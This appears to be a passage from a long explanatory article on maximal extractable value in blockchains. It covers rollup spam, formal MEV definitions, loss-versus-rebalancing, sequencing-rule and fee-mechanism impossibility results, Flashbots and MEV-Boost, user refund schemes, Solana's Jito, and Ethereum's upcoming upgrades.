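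*There Will Be Spam* found that most of the speculative arbitrage bots on the two rollups lost money after counting the cost of their empty transactions. That is worse than the zero profit the formula predicts. Some operators may have overestimated the prize or underestimated the number of rivals, and either mistake leads to more attempts than the prize can pay for.

Extra capacity made the problem worse. Base raised its limits after an Ethereum upgrade in March 2024 made rollups much cheaper to run. By June 2025, gas used by spam had grown 184-fold and gas used by everything else 11.4-fold, and spam had absorbed about half of the capacity added through early 2025. When Base cut its capacity target from 70 million to 50 million units of gas that month, spam fell by 34% over the next 30 days and other use fell by 24%. A full archive of Base now takes 9.0 terabytes, while one of Ethereum, which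 is eight years older, takes 3.5.

Raising the fee could reduce the number of attempts. Under the formula, doubling it to $0.10 cuts attempts to 999, although the bots still spend about $100 in total. Base introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and raised it in steps. *Blockspace Under Pressure* compares daily use after each step with daily use over an equally long period before it.

| Step | New minimum (gwei) | Change in spam | Change in other use |
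|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | 0.0002 | −40% | +9% |
| 18 December 2025 | 0.0005 | −55% | +19% |
| 23 January 2026 | 0.001 | +104% | −6% |
| 3 February 2026 | 0.002 | +48% | −6% |
| 20 February 2026 | 0.005 | −20% | −3% |

The second step multiplied the minimum by 2.5, which should have cut attempts by about 60%, close to the 55% drop that followed. But spam rose after each of the next two steps. *Blockspace Under Pressure* suggests that volatile prices may have created more arbitrage at the time. Under the formula, a larger prize supports more attempts, so the individual steps are a poor test when the prize is also changing. The longer record is more convincing, since spam's share of gas on Base fell from 27% to around 10% and stayed mostly below 10% from March to June 2026.

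Arbitrum doubled its minimum price in January 2026, and over the next 90 days spam fell by 23% and other use by 16%. The formula predicts that spam would fall by about half if nothing else changed. A minimum price probably does reduce spam, but by less than the formula predicts.

Ranking transactions by fee, as Base mainly does, has not removed the waste, but it seems to push spam towards the later, cheaper positions in a block. Between January 2024 and June 2025, the first half of blocks contained only 42% of the spam gas.

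### What decides where the profit goes

The number of bots is a poor guide to who keeps the profit. Whoever controls transaction order collects nearly all of it when at least two bots have found the same trade, value it about equally and pay nothing if they lose. A bot keeps a substantial share when its rivals have missed the trade or when it can sell the asset on better terms than they can. Nobody keeps much when bots must pay to find out whether a profitable trade exists and the network must process every attempt.

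On Ethereum, the ordering controller's share then passes from the builder to the proposer. By the same bidding argument, a builder must hand the proposer nearly everything if a rival can assemble an equally valuable block, but exclusive order flow can prevent rivals from doing so. Zhang and colleagues traced 71% of builders' trading-related revenue to just 75 exclusive flows. Titan, which was not integrated with any searcher, kept an estimated $92 million as a builder in the 19 months that Wu and colleagues studied.

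## Can the value be designed away?

Bidding determines who keeps the profit from a trade. Many designers would prefer rules that leave no profit to bid for, but several features of a ledger like Ethereum make that difficult. Transactions conflict, so a person or a rule has to put one before another. The order changes the result, because every trade on an AMM moves the price for the next one. Contracts call one another, so a trade in one can change what another pays out. Anyone may send a transaction or publish a contract, so the designer can't admit only well-behaved players. An AMM's price stays where the last trade left it until somebody finds it worthwhile to trade again.

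A ledger without these features may have no MEV. Sun's informal theory, *This is MEV*, gives Bitcoin as an example, where users mostly send payments that don't interfere with one another. MEV becomes a problem when people use the ledger to trade.

### What the definitions count

Mancino and Sevim's formula measures what a perfect searcher could take from one set of pending transactions. Babel, Daian and colleagues (2021), in *Clockwork Finance*, name the player and allow for several blocks in a row. Let s be the state of the ledger, P a player, and F the set of sequences of k blocks that P could add. The extractable value is

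EV(P, F, s) = max over (B₁, …, Bₖ) in F of Σ [balanceₖ(a) − balance₀(a)],

where the sum runs over P's accounts a, and balance₀ and balanceₖ are their holdings of ETH before the first block and after the last. MEV is the case in which F contains every block that P could make as proposer, using other people's pending transactions and any that P can sign.

The definition is based only on the present state. Babel and colleagues give the example of a transaction that earns a proposer 1 ETH now but would earn 10 ETH after somebody else changes a contract. The formula counts 1 ETH, because counting 10 would require a forecast of what everyone else will do. The definition also leaves out sabotage, since it assumes that P wants only money, and it leaves out how unlikely P is to get k blocks in a row. Within those limits it covers any profitable attack, including ones that nobody has thought of. Babel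 and colleagues used it to search models of four large trading and lending contracts without programming in any attack strategy, and found an average of $56 million a month in extractable value.

Their definition also gives a test for combinations of contracts. Suppose a contract holds 100 ETH and offers a bet. A player adds another 100 ETH and wins all 200 if, before a deadline, a certain pool holds more ETH than tokens. The pool charges no fee and holds 1,000 ETH and 1,100 tokens. The player buys tokens for 49 ETH, which leaves 1,049 ETH and about 1,048.6 tokens in the pool. They collect the 200 ETH, sell the tokens back for 49 ETH and come out 100 ETH ahead. Both contracts work as written, and the weakness lies in the connection between them. In the test, a new contract is safe to add if it raises MEV by no more than a chosen fraction ε:

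MEV(P, s′) ≤ (1 + ε) × MEV(P, s),

where s′ is the state with the new contract. A contract that passes today may fail tomorrow, since the answer depends on the state of the ledger and a hostile newcomer can often break a safe combination at little cost.

Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2026), in *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*, object to judging a new contract by whether it raises the ledger's total MEV. An attacker could empty the contract without raising total MEV, if doing so destroyed an equally valuable opportunity elsewhere. And a contract that gives its money away on purpose fails the test, although nothing else on the ledger affects it. They instead measure the largest loss that attackers can inflict on the new contract, and ask whether access to the rest of the ledger makes that loss larger. It doesn't if attackers' dealings elsewhere can't change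 what the contract observes and some further conditions on how tokens move are met. A designer can therefore remove the flaw in the bet by not reading the price from a pool where anyone can move it. But this doesn't prevent arbitrage against the pool itself.

Sun defines MEV as a tax paid to whoever coordinates everyone else. Suppose one outcome is worth 10 to Alice and 8 to Bob, and another is worth 1 to Alice and 9 to Bob. If they would reach the second on their own, a coordinator who arranges the first raises the total value from 10 to 18 and can keep the extra 8 while leaving both as well off as before. In economics, the price of anarchy is the gap between the best outcome and the worst one people would settle into on their own. Sun's result assumes that everyone acts strategically and can make binding side deals at almost no cost. If some users are naive, whatever others take from them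 adds to the MEV.

Sun also argues that a fix tends to recreate the problem, because any new mechanism needs a coordinator who can collect the tax in turn. Arbitrum's fast lane fits this pattern, since its main bidders soon switched from bidding in the auction to buying from a reseller. But Sun offers the argument as an analogy with incompleteness theorems in logic and doesn't prove it.

### What a stale price costs

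The pool in the earlier example holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC. If the outside price of ETH rises from 2,000 to 2,100 USDC, an arbitrageur buys 24.10 ETH from the pool for 49,390 USDC, sells it outside for 50,610 and keeps about 1,220. If the price then falls back to 2,000, the arbitrageur buys 24.10 ETH outside for 48,200 USDC, sells it to the pool for 49,390 and keeps another 1,190.

The pool now holds exactly what it started with, so its owners may not notice that they missed a gain of 2,410 USDC. The same two trades at outside prices, selling at 2,100 and buying back at 2,000, would have earned them that much. Milionis, Moallemi, Roughgarden and Zhang named this shortfall loss-versus-rebalancing.

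For a constant-product pool the size of the loss follows from a little algebra. If the price changes by a fraction r, the pool loses a share of its value equal to

(√(1 + r) − 1)² / 2 ≈ r²/8.

The pool loses value whichever way the price moves. On average r² equals the variance of the price change, σ², so the pool loses σ²/8 of its value per unit of time. With daily volatility of 5%, that is 0.05²/8 = 0.0003125, or about 3.1 basis points a day. The example pool, worth $4 million, would lose about $1,250 a day, or roughly 11% of its value over a year. If it charged a 0.3% fee, ordinary customers would have to trade about a tenth of the pool's value every day for the fees to cover the loss.

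The formula assumes a price that moves randomly without jumps, no trading fee, and arbitrageurs who act at once and can trade any amount elsewhere without moving the price. A fee lowers the real loss because arbitrageurs ignore price gaps too small to cover it. The calculation doesn't depend on who orders the transactions. The loss comes from offering to trade at an old price, as it does for a market maker on a stock exchange, so an honest proposer can't prevent it. A pool could instead follow a published outside price, but its owners would have to trust the publisher, and bots could race to trade before each update.

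### Can a rule for ordering transactions remove the profit?

Nodes receive transactions in different orders, so a blockchain cannot always process them in order of arrival. If one node sees A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then a majority sees A before B, B before C and C before A, and no sequence respects all three. *Time Is Money* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) reviews the many protocols that use a looser version of arrival order and concludes that a fast enough attacker can get around each of them. Random order encourages bots to send many copies of a trade, as they already do on rollups, so that one copy probably lands ahead of the target.

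Ferreira and Parkes (2022), in *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules*, study transaction-ordering rules that others can check afterwards. The ordering controller chooses which transactions to include and may add its own, but it must arrange them in an order that the rule allows, given the pool's state at the start of the block. Ferreira and Parkes prove that, for a constant-product pool, under any such rule there is a block with only three user transactions in which the controller gains tokens without giving any up.

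The proof relies on the rule having no way to identify who owns each order. It uses a block containing n identical orders to buy two units of a token and n identical orders to sell one, where n is at least three. The controller owns one buy and two sells, so its holding of the token doesn't change. In any ordering, at least one buy pays less per unit than two of the sells receive, because the buys take out twice as many units as the sells put in, which makes the token scarcer. Since the buys are identical and so are the sells, those three orders could be the controller's, which would give it a profit.

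No rule removes every profit, but Ferreira and Parkes found one that protects users, the greedy sequencing rule. As long as both buys and sells remain, the next transaction must be a buy if the pool holds at least as much of the token as it did at the start of the block, and a sell if it holds less. Once only buys or only sells remain, they can go in any order. The rule defeats the simple sandwich, in which the bot's sell is the only one in the block. After the bot's opening purchase, the pool holds less of the token than it did at the start, so the bot's sell must come next, before the user's purchase.

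The proof's block with n = 3 shows both the leak and the protection. The pool starts with 12 units of token A and 12 of token B, and the greedy rule allows this order:

| Step | Owner | Order | Token B paid or received | Token A left in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller | Buy 2 A | pays 2.40 | 10 |
| 2 | Controller | Sell 1 A | receives 1.31 | 11 |
| 3 | User | Sell 1 A | receives 1.09 | 12 |
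| 4 | User | Buy 2 A | pays 2.40 | 10 |
| 5 | Controller | Sell 1 A | receives 1.31 | 11 |
| 6 | User | Buy 2 A | pays 2.91 | 9 |

The controller gains 0.22 of token B. Ferreira and Parkes guarantee that each user whose order the controller includes either does at least as well as they would alone in the block, or gets a worse price from which the controller gains nothing. A user alone in this block would pay 2.40 to buy or receive 0.92 to sell. The buyer at step 4 pays exactly 2.40, and the seller at step 3 receives more than 0.92. The buyer at step 6 pays more than 2.40, but only because others bought first, and the controller would earn the same without that order.

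The rule guarantees only a minimum, though. Without the controller's trades, the seller would have followed the first buyer and received 1.31, so the controller's 0.22 would have gone to the seller. The rule also doesn't stop a controller from leaving a transaction out, and its guarantee covers only pools of two tokens and controllers who don't plan across several blocks. An arbitrageur can still buy from a pool with a stale price at the start of a block without breaking the rule.

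### Can a fee auction stay simple?

The other impossibility result concerns the fees users pay for a place in a block. Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design with Active Block Producers*, look for mechanisms with two properties. Every user has a bid that is best whatever the others bid and whoever produces the block, and the producer, who can publish any block, does best by publishing the one the mechanism recommends. Some mechanisms have both properties if producers care only about fees. If producers can also profit from the transactions themselves, for instance by trading straight after them, only mechanisms that never charge users have both.

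Suppose a mechanism charges an honest user $6 in a certain block. Suppose also that a second producer would earn so much from trading on that user's transaction that it would include the transaction at any bid. With this producer, the user could bid zero and be included for free, since nobody pays more than they bid. Bidding honestly is as good for the user only if they pay nothing that way too. But the payment depends only on the block and the bids, which are the same for both producers, so an honest user must also pay nothing with the first producer. This contradicts the $6 charge.

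Bahrani and colleagues also prove that mechanisms charging nothing can't guarantee anything close to the most valuable use of block space, because a producer may leave out urgent transactions and fill the block with nearly worthless ones that it can profit from.

The result matters in practice for Ethereum, which sets a base fee for each transaction and destroys the proceeds. When producers are also traders, some users can gain by bidding below the base fee in the hope that a producer will cover the difference. The more a producer can extract from a transaction, the more its sender may gain by underbidding. However, the theorem uses a demanding standard, under which a user's bid must be best against every conceivable producer. It also doesn't cover harm from sandwich attacks, because it assumes that users care only about getting into the block and not about the price they trade at. Bahrani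 and colleagues see three ways forward: accept that bidding will be complicated, restrict what producers can do, or add competition that reveals what a transaction is worth to producers.

### Which assumption each remedy removes

Ferreira and Parkes's theorem assumes that trades execute one after another at changing prices. An exchange can instead collect trades and settle them all at one price, regardless of their order, as in the frequent batch auctions proposed for stocks. A sandwich bot that bought and sold in the same batch would gain nothing, because both trades would settle at the same price. Arbitrageurs could still profit from stale prices, but less than under one-by-one execution if several of them bid in the same batch.

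*Positive Sum microstructure design is the last bottleneck*, an undated forum essay, describes a version in which traders commit to sealed orders, pay a deposit and reveal the orders once the batch has closed. According to the essay, traders can still profit from trading across batches, from manipulating prices that other contracts read, and from speed. The design also gives up some efficiency, and honest bidding is only approximately the best strategy, though the approximation improves as the number of traders grows. A trader who dislikes what others reveal can keep their own order secret and lose the deposit, so the deposit has to be larger than the gain from backing out. Ferreira and Parkes add that batches take time and computation on a ledger that executes transactions one by one. If buys and sells in a batch don't match, somebody also has to trade the remainder elsewhere, often with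 an ordinary AMM, where the sequence of trades matters again.

Encryption can stop the controller from reading a transaction before placing it. A committee, a secure chip or a time-consuming puzzle opens the transactions once their order is final. Chen and colleagues point out that the sender's identity and the timing still leak, and that key holders may be tempted to use their keys early. They cite a proof by Wadhwa and others that self-interested committee members can always collude to leak the contents in a way they can deny. Encryption also does little to protect a pool whose price is out of date, because an arbitrageur needs only the pool's public price and the outside price to send an encrypted trade.

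Chen and colleagues prefer to leave transactions readable and make copying them unprofitable. A lottery chooses the winner, and a bid of b gets a weight of bᵏ, with k above 1, so doubling a bid more than doubles its weight. Suppose a trade is worth $1,000, losers pay their full bids and k is 2. If the finder bids $500, a copycat who also bids $500 wins half the time and breaks even on average, and any other bid loses money. The finder keeps $500 if the copycat stays out. If losers paid only a tenth of their bids, the finder could keep at most about $91. The scheme also depends on the network including everyone's transactions, and the equilibrium proof covers a contest between one user and one attacker.

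An exchange can auction the right to make the first trade against its pool in each block and give the proceeds to the pool's owners. This keeps whoever controls transaction ordering from collecting the value of the exchange's stale price. Arbitrageurs still correct the price, and if two bidders value the opportunity about equally, the owners should recover most of what they lose to arbitrage.

The auction would not recover all of the value, partly because bidders hold back when they are unsure of the outside price. If the owners captured the same share as Arbitrum's auction, 27% to 54%, the $4 million pool would recover between about $340 and $675 of its daily $1,250. An auction held just before each block should do better, because bidders would have less to guess. But whoever runs it could ignore bids or favour a friend. The proposer would still decide whether the winning trade gets into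 the block, and could demand a share for including it.

An AMM's price follows the market only if somebody profits from correcting it. Hiding or reordering customers' trades can't remove that profit, but an auction can return much of it to the pool's owners. A sandwich attack, which does nothing to correct the price, requires someone to read a pending order and trade before and after it at different prices. Designers can prevent either step, but doing so adds delay or computation, or requires trust in whoever holds the keys.

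## Why did protocols license extraction instead of banning it?

No ordering rule removes every profit from a ledger that hosts AMMs, so a protocol that bans extraction has to identify and punish the extractors. Ethereum's accounts don't reveal their owners, and in 2020 nobody supervised the miners who chose the order of transactions. A ban would also have had to distinguish sandwich attacks from arbitrage and liquidations, which are useful. Instead, a private group built an auction for extraction, and miners adopted it because it paid them. "License" is a loose word here, since no authority issued a permit. Ethereum's developers are only now writing part of the arrangement into the protocol.

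### The diagnosis of 2020

The group was Flashbots, a research and development organization that *Frontrunning the MEV crisis* (Gosselin, 2020) introduced on 22 November 2020. Its software had scanned 443,000 Ethereum blocks and classified the bots' transactions. Flashbots estimated that inefficient extraction had wasted 10,000 of those blocks, and that removing the waste would raise Ethereum's capacity by at least 2.4%. It told a forum reader that the true gain was probably much higher.

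Bots took at least 0.34 ETH per block from arbitrage and liquidations and passed only 18.7% of it to miners in fees, so miners had reason to run the trades themselves or make private deals with traders. In a companion essay, Flashbots reported that closed channels between traders and miners were already spreading and warned that MEV could become "an insiders' game". Flashbots compared its own proposal with the two existing arrangements.

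| | Open bidding in the mempool | Closed channels | Flashbots' auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can take part | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saves block space | No | No | Yes |
| Hides a trade from rivals until it is in a block | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps losing bids off the ledger | No | No | Yes |
| Hides a trade from the miner | No | No | No |
| Stops miners from reversing a trade by rewriting blocks | No | No | No |

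These are Flashbots' ratings of its own product, but it conceded the last two rows and said that a lasting solution would need both.

### A sealed auction for miners

The auction ran on MEV-Geth, a modified version of a widely used Ethereum program. A searcher put transactions into a bundle, an ordered list valid for one particular block, and sent it privately to miners. Flashbots soon added a relay, a server that passed bundles on. The miner scored each bundle by what it paid per unit of gas:

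score = (direct payment to the miner + Σ gas price × gas used) / Σ gas used.

Suppose one bundle pays 0.3 ETH and uses 300,000 gas, while another pays 0.5 ETH and uses 1,000,000 gas. The first pays 1,000 gwei per unit of gas and the second pays 500. The miner puts the first at the top of the block, despite its smaller total payment, because it leaves more room for other paying transactions.

Losing bundles never entered the block, so they cost nothing. A searcher could also make the payment part of the trade, so that the miner received it only if the trade succeeded. Under open bidding, both bots had paid, and the ledger had stored the loser's failed transaction.

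The miner could still read the bundles and copy the trades. Searchers' only defence was to stop sending bundles to a miner who copied them. That threat is effective when there are few miners and each has a lot of future income to lose. Mining was concentrated enough for this. Two pools together held a majority of Ethereum's mining power in November 2021, according to David Rosenthal on DSHR's Blog (2022).

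### MEV-Boost, step by step

In September 2022 validators replaced miners. Searchers could hardly vet them all, and most validators were too small to run competitive bots. MEV-Boost, Flashbots' next system, let a proposer sell the right to assemble its block. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Boost+* that MEV-Boost was meant to lower the entry barrier for proposers, so that small validators could stay in business.

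A sale of this kind needs a go-between. If the proposer could read the block before committing to it, it could copy the profitable trades. If the proposer committed first, the builder could send an invalid block or none at all. MEV-Boost therefore has a relay hold the block until the proposer commits. *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (2024) describes how this chain works.

1. A user sends a transaction to the public mempool, where everyone can read it, or to a private service. In the second case the user trusts the service and its builders not to trade ahead of them.
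2. A searcher sends a bundle and a bid to one or more builders. The searcher trusts them not to copy the trade or take the bundle apart.
3. A builder combines bundles and other transactions into a full block and sends it to a relay, with a bid for the proposer. The builder trusts the relay not to leak the contents.
4. The relay checks that the block is valid and pays what the bid promises, and then shows the proposer only a summary and the bid. Some relays, known as optimistic relays, accept blocks first and check them afterwards. The proposer trusts the relay on both points.
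5. The proposer's software collects offers from the relays it is connected to and picks the highest. The proposer signs the summary without seeing the transactions. If it signed a second block for the same turn, it would lose part of its deposit.
6. The relay publishes the full block, and the proposer receives its payment. If the relay fails to publish, the proposer has signed a block that nobody can use and loses the income from that turn.

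The miners' auction required searchers to trust miners. MEV-Boost removes that need by hiding the trades from the proposer, but it requires trust in builders and relays, which the protocol doesn't supervise.

### What the auctions fixed

The auctions reduced waste, but it is uncertain by how much. Spam makes up a much smaller share of transactions on Ethereum than on Optimism and Base, which generally lack bundling services, but low fees on those networks explain part of the gap. That comparison also doesn't show how much Ethereum improved, because *There Will Be Spam* counted transactions, while Flashbots had estimated wasted block space in 2020. If Flashbots' lower bound was close to the truth, there was not much waste to remove.

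The effect on fees is harder to establish. Searchers who use the auction no longer push up gas prices by bidding against each other in public, but the bots' fees made up only 3.7% of all transaction fees in Flashbots' sample. Ethereum also introduced its base fee in August 2021, within months of the auction's start, so changes in fees over time can't be attributed to the auction alone.

Small validators gained most clearly. MEV-Boost offers someone running one validator at home the same bids as a company running thousands, without the need for bots or private deals. Without the auction, operators with the best bots would have earned more per block and could have used the income to add validators. A small validator still proposes rarely and may wait a long time for a lucrative block.

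Users gained much less, because a bundle can contain a sandwich, with the victim's pending transaction between the attacker's two. In the open mempool, another trade could land between the three transactions and spoil the attack, but a bundle executes in the stated order or not at all. Flashbots let anyone send a bundle and hoped that open access would keep MEV from going to a few insiders, but Cointelegraph's *Famigerato bot "sandwich attack" Jaredfromsubway.eth sfruttato per bottino di $7,5 milioni* links about 70% of the sandwiches on Ethereum between November 2024 and October 2025 to one bot, jaredfromsubway.eth.

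### How much of the profit comes back to users

In its founding documents, Flashbots admitted that extraction mostly benefited traders and miners, and anticipated that users would need a share. It released a test version of MEV-Share in April 2023, as The Block's *Flashbots rolls out MEV-Share to distribute profits with Ethereum users* (2023) reported. The user sends a transaction through a private channel called Flashbots Protect. Searchers then compete to trade directly after it, known as backrunning, but may not trade in front of it.

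By default, searchers see only an identifying code and, for trades on the common exchanges, which pool the user traded in, but not the size or direction of the trade. A searcher can still send a contract that reads the pool's balances when it runs, calculates the profitable trade, and reverses if there isn't one. According to Flashbots' *Settings Guide*, the sender of the transaction receives 90% of the winning searcher's payment and the validator receives 10%.

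The user therefore gets 90% of what the searcher pays after taking its own cut. In an example in *Boost+*, the searcher pays 80% of its revenue, so the user would receive 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the backrun's value. The fee-free pool with 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC gives an example in money, if the pool's price matches the outside price before the user buys.

| User spends | Price gap left in the pool | Value of the backrun | User's refund |
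|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 USDC | 0.1% | 0.50 USDC | 0.36 USDC |
| 10,000 USDC | 1.0% | 49.75 USDC | 35.82 USDC |
| 100,000 USDC | 10.25% | 4,762 USDC | 3,429 USDC |

A swap ten times larger produces a refund roughly a hundred times larger. Most of the money would therefore go to people who make large trades in shallow pools, and it would return only part of what the shallow pool cost them. If the pool charged a 0.3% fee, a 0.1% gap would be too small to trade on, and the user in the first row, whose swap is probably the closest to an ordinary one, would receive nothing. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Block Ordering Can Reward Searchers and Cut Swap Output* (2026) points out that the 90% share doesn't guarantee any payout.

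Other conditions also reduce refunds. By default, Protect sends transactions only to Flashbots' own builder, so they can't be included until that builder wins a block. Protect keeps trying for 25 blocks, or five minutes. About 10% of Ethereum's blocks contain no private transactions. A user who wants faster service can share the transaction with every registered builder, but then more of the payment goes to the validator. A user who hides all of a transaction's details except its identifying code will very likely receive less, according to Flashbots. Flashbots changed when it shares transactions with other builders to make refunds more likely, which implies that some transactions were earning none.

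MEV Blocker, a rival service, passes on the whole payment. *Private MEV Protection RPCs* (2025) explains that the service shows searchers each transaction without its signature, so they can't submit it themselves. Some of these transactions are fake, and the service discards any bundle built around one.

Flashbots also refunds part of users' fees. Flashbots' *Gas Fee Refunds* says this money comes from the profit of BuilderNet, the block-building network Flashbots uses. Users who send their transactions only to BuilderNet increase its profit and receive more. *MEV Ecosystem Evolution From Ethereum 1.0* (2024) distinguishes private order flow, which skips the mempool but can reach several builders, from exclusive order flow, which reaches only one. Refunds can pay users to make their private order flow exclusive.

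### Solana closes a window

Solana has no public mempool, because users' transactions go straight to the validator who will soon make a block. But validators running software from Jito Labs received their transactions through a Jito relayer, and searchers could read them and bid to have bundles of transactions included. *No Place to Hide* (2026), a study of sandwich attacks on transactions sent through protected channels, says this amounted to a public mempool for part of Solana's traffic.

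In March 2024 Jito shut down the feed, citing "negative externalities impacting users on Solana", and the number of sandwiches in the study dropped abruptly. Jito kept auctioning bundles, so searchers could still buy a position but no longer read other people's orders through Jito.

The attacks continued through private channels. Organizations that assign stake on behalf of token holders responded by withdrawing it from validators they had identified as helping the attackers. A validator with less stake makes fewer blocks and earns less, so this is about as close to a ban as an open network gets. Even so, *No Place to Hide*, which covers several blockchains, reports by far the most protected sandwiches on Solana.

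Protos' *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades* reports an allegation by Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs that the validator company Everstake sells a private live feed of pending trades for $4,000 a month and pays other validators at least 10 SOL a month, about $1,000, to contribute their traffic. He traced payments to several validator companies, one of which allegedly received more than 950 SOL. Everstake says that it filters the feed to prevent sandwiching and doesn't encourage it. The payments suggest that a market in early access exists, but they don't show how many buyers use it to attack users. Users can't tell which validators copy their traffic and can't opt out.

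Validators who refuse to take part in extraction may also give up income. EconoTimes' *Solana’s GBX Launches Mainnet Auctions With Two Competing Builders* (2026) reports on GBX, a new system that auctions the ordering of Solana transactions and covers roughly 5% of the network's stake. By GBX's own figures, its validators earn 1.2 to 1.3 times the average reward. Bitcoinist's *Flowra Launches Open Orderflow Auction For Solana Validators* describes another such auction, which runs in 200-millisecond rounds and opened in August 2026, two years after Jito closed its feed.

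### Encryption and Ethereum's next upgrades

Ethereum could hide pending transactions from the public by encrypting the mempool. COINTURK's *Ethereum’da 7,5 milyon dolarlık şaşırtan kayıp! Bu saldırının arkasında ne var?* reports that Vitalik Buterin has argued for this. In June 2026 Bastian Aue, an Ethereum Foundation executive, called harmful MEV a core problem for the protocol, according to NewsBTC's *Ethereum Foundation Executive Says MEV Is Becoming Crypto’s Next Cypherpunk Fight* (2026).

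However, encryption is not yet at the front of Ethereum's upgrade schedule. In September 2026 the Ethereum Foundation ranked 62 proposals for Hegotá, the upgrade that follows the upcoming Glamsterdam, and declined 28 of them. None of the proposals that The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026) names in the top two tiers would encrypt the mempool.

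One of the two proposals rated "must-ship" is FOCIL, which lets a committee of validators force a block to include valid transactions from the public mempool. It would stop a dominant builder from excluding a user's transaction, but it wouldn't hide that transaction from sandwich bots. In late November some developers wanted to drop even FOCIL and concentrate on protecting Ethereum from quantum computers. The Block reports that they postponed the decision.

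A partial substitute for encryption already in use is the trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that should keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. In Flashbots' fast mode, searchers' programs inside such an environment can read the whole transaction, but the searchers themselves see it only after five minutes. The user has to trust the hardware and whoever set it up.

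The Glamsterdam upgrade will write the sale of blocks into Ethereum's rules, under the name enshrined proposer-builder separation. Chowdhary (2026), in *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation*, explains that the sale now depends on intermediaries and side agreements that Ethereum doesn't guarantee. Under the new rules, the proposer commits to a builder's bid, the builder reveals the block, and a committee of validators votes on whether it arrived on time. These steps replace much of the relay's job. The committee doesn't judge the order of transactions inside the block, so a builder may still include a sandwich. Searchers will still have to trust builders with their bundles.

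Glamsterdam has been live on the Sepolia test network since 6 October 2026. Developers had planned to activate it on Hoodi, the last test network, on 26 October, but postponed it because new gas prices could make some existing contracts fail. The new Hoodi date is 15 December (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*). Ethereum itself had no activation date as of 1 December, but a Foundation official called mid-January the earliest viable date (Ng, *Ethereum devs set Glamsterdam’s Hoodi rollout for mid-December after delays*). According to CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date*, activation is expected in late January or early February, and the gas changes could affect an estimated 15,000 contracts.

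Protocols can also keep licensing extraction but change how the auction works. In July 2025 Base replaced each two-second auction with ten 200-millisecond auctions. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) compared 3,032 searchers with 8,053 similarly active addresses and found that the change cut searchers' priority fees by 59% of their earlier average. Searchers had less time to outbid one another. Anchuri and colleagues argue that users ultimately bear these fees through worse prices, but lower fees may also leave searchers with more profit. In September 2026 Arbitrum voted to replace Timeboost with a fee auction of this kind.

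*Boost+* proposes a larger change, in which builders would submit their algorithms to a trusted execution environment that runs them on everyone's transactions and chooses the best block. Each searcher would pay roughly the value that their transaction takes away from others. When two searchers want the same arbitrage, this works like a second-price auction. A searcher whose trade conflicts with no one else's would pay nothing, so they would do best to bid honestly and would gain nothing by sending the trade exclusively to one builder. The analysis assumes that the hardware is secure and that the proposer has chosen to use the system, but a proposer who could earn more through MEV-Boost would have a reason to stay there.

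### Four responses compared

| Response | Example | Evidence in its favour | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Jito closes its feed; stake withdrawn from suspect validators | Abrupt fall in detected sandwiches after March 2024 | Attacks through private channels; alleged sale of early access |
| License | Flashbots' auction; MEV-Boost | Losing bids stay off the ledger; small validators receive the same bids as large ones | Sandwiches on Ethereum, about 70% of them by one bot |
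| Refund | MEV-Share; MEV Blocker | The sender receives 90% or 100% of the winning payment | Little or nothing for small swaps; a reason to favour one builder |
| Redesign | Base's shorter auctions; enshrined separation | Searchers' priority fees fell by 59% of their earlier average on Base | Builders can still place sandwiches; enshrined separation runs only on a test network |

Defenders of licensing say a ban would mostly have bound honest participants. Miners and traders were already making private deals in 2020, and an open auction at least let everyone bid and left a record. It also kept the bots' failed attempts from interfering with other users' transactions and gave small validators an income that only large ones could have earned alone. Solana gives this argument some support, because access to pending trades was apparently sold privately after Jito stopped offering it.

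Critics reply that the auctions made the harmful trades safer and more profitable. A sandwich bundle cannot fail halfway, and most proposers now receive part of the proceeds, so the people who would have to approve a ban would lose money from it. The investment firm Galaxy estimated that miners and operators made $730 million from MEV in 2021. Rosenthal notes that front-running is illegal in conventional finance, although high-speed traders arguably use similar techniques. Flashbots released the software in a post that also listed "Should we build a 'good' auction mechanism" among the questions for a planned paper on ethics.

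The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without the auctions, and Ethereum's record can't settle that. The best available evidence is the fall in sandwiches on Solana, which supports the critics on one point: attacks became rarer when Jito, a licensed company, stopped showing searchers other people's orders. But Jito did not have to end its auction to achieve this, because a protocol or company can sell a place in the block without also selling a view of customers' pending trades. MEV-Share comes close to this, since it reveals little by default and forbids trades in front of the user, but it covers only people who choose a private channel. Ethereum's public mempool still shows everyone else's orders to the bots, and builders remain free to accept the sandwiches made from them.

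## Why did licensed extraction concentrate power over blocks?

Anyone may bid in MEV-Boost, the auction in which Ethereum's proposers sell the right to assemble a block, yet two builders now make nearly 80% of blocks. The auction gives small validators the same offers as large ones, but it also rewards builders that hold transactions their rivals lack. Searchers have good reason to give those transactions to a builder that already wins often.

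### How a small lead grows

Suppose builders A and B both hold public order flow worth 0.10 ETH, and a searcher sends only A some trades worth another 0.03 ETH. B would lose money on any bid above 0.10 ETH, so A wins by bidding about 0.10 ETH and keeps about 0.03 ETH, which it can share with the searcher. The public order flow adds the same amount to both bids, so it raises the price of the block without affecting who wins or how much A keeps.

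Another searcher now arrives with a trade and offers 0.02 ETH to have it included.

| Searcher sends the trade to | A's block (ETH) | B's block (ETH) | Proposer receives | A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both builders | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Only A | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Only B | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

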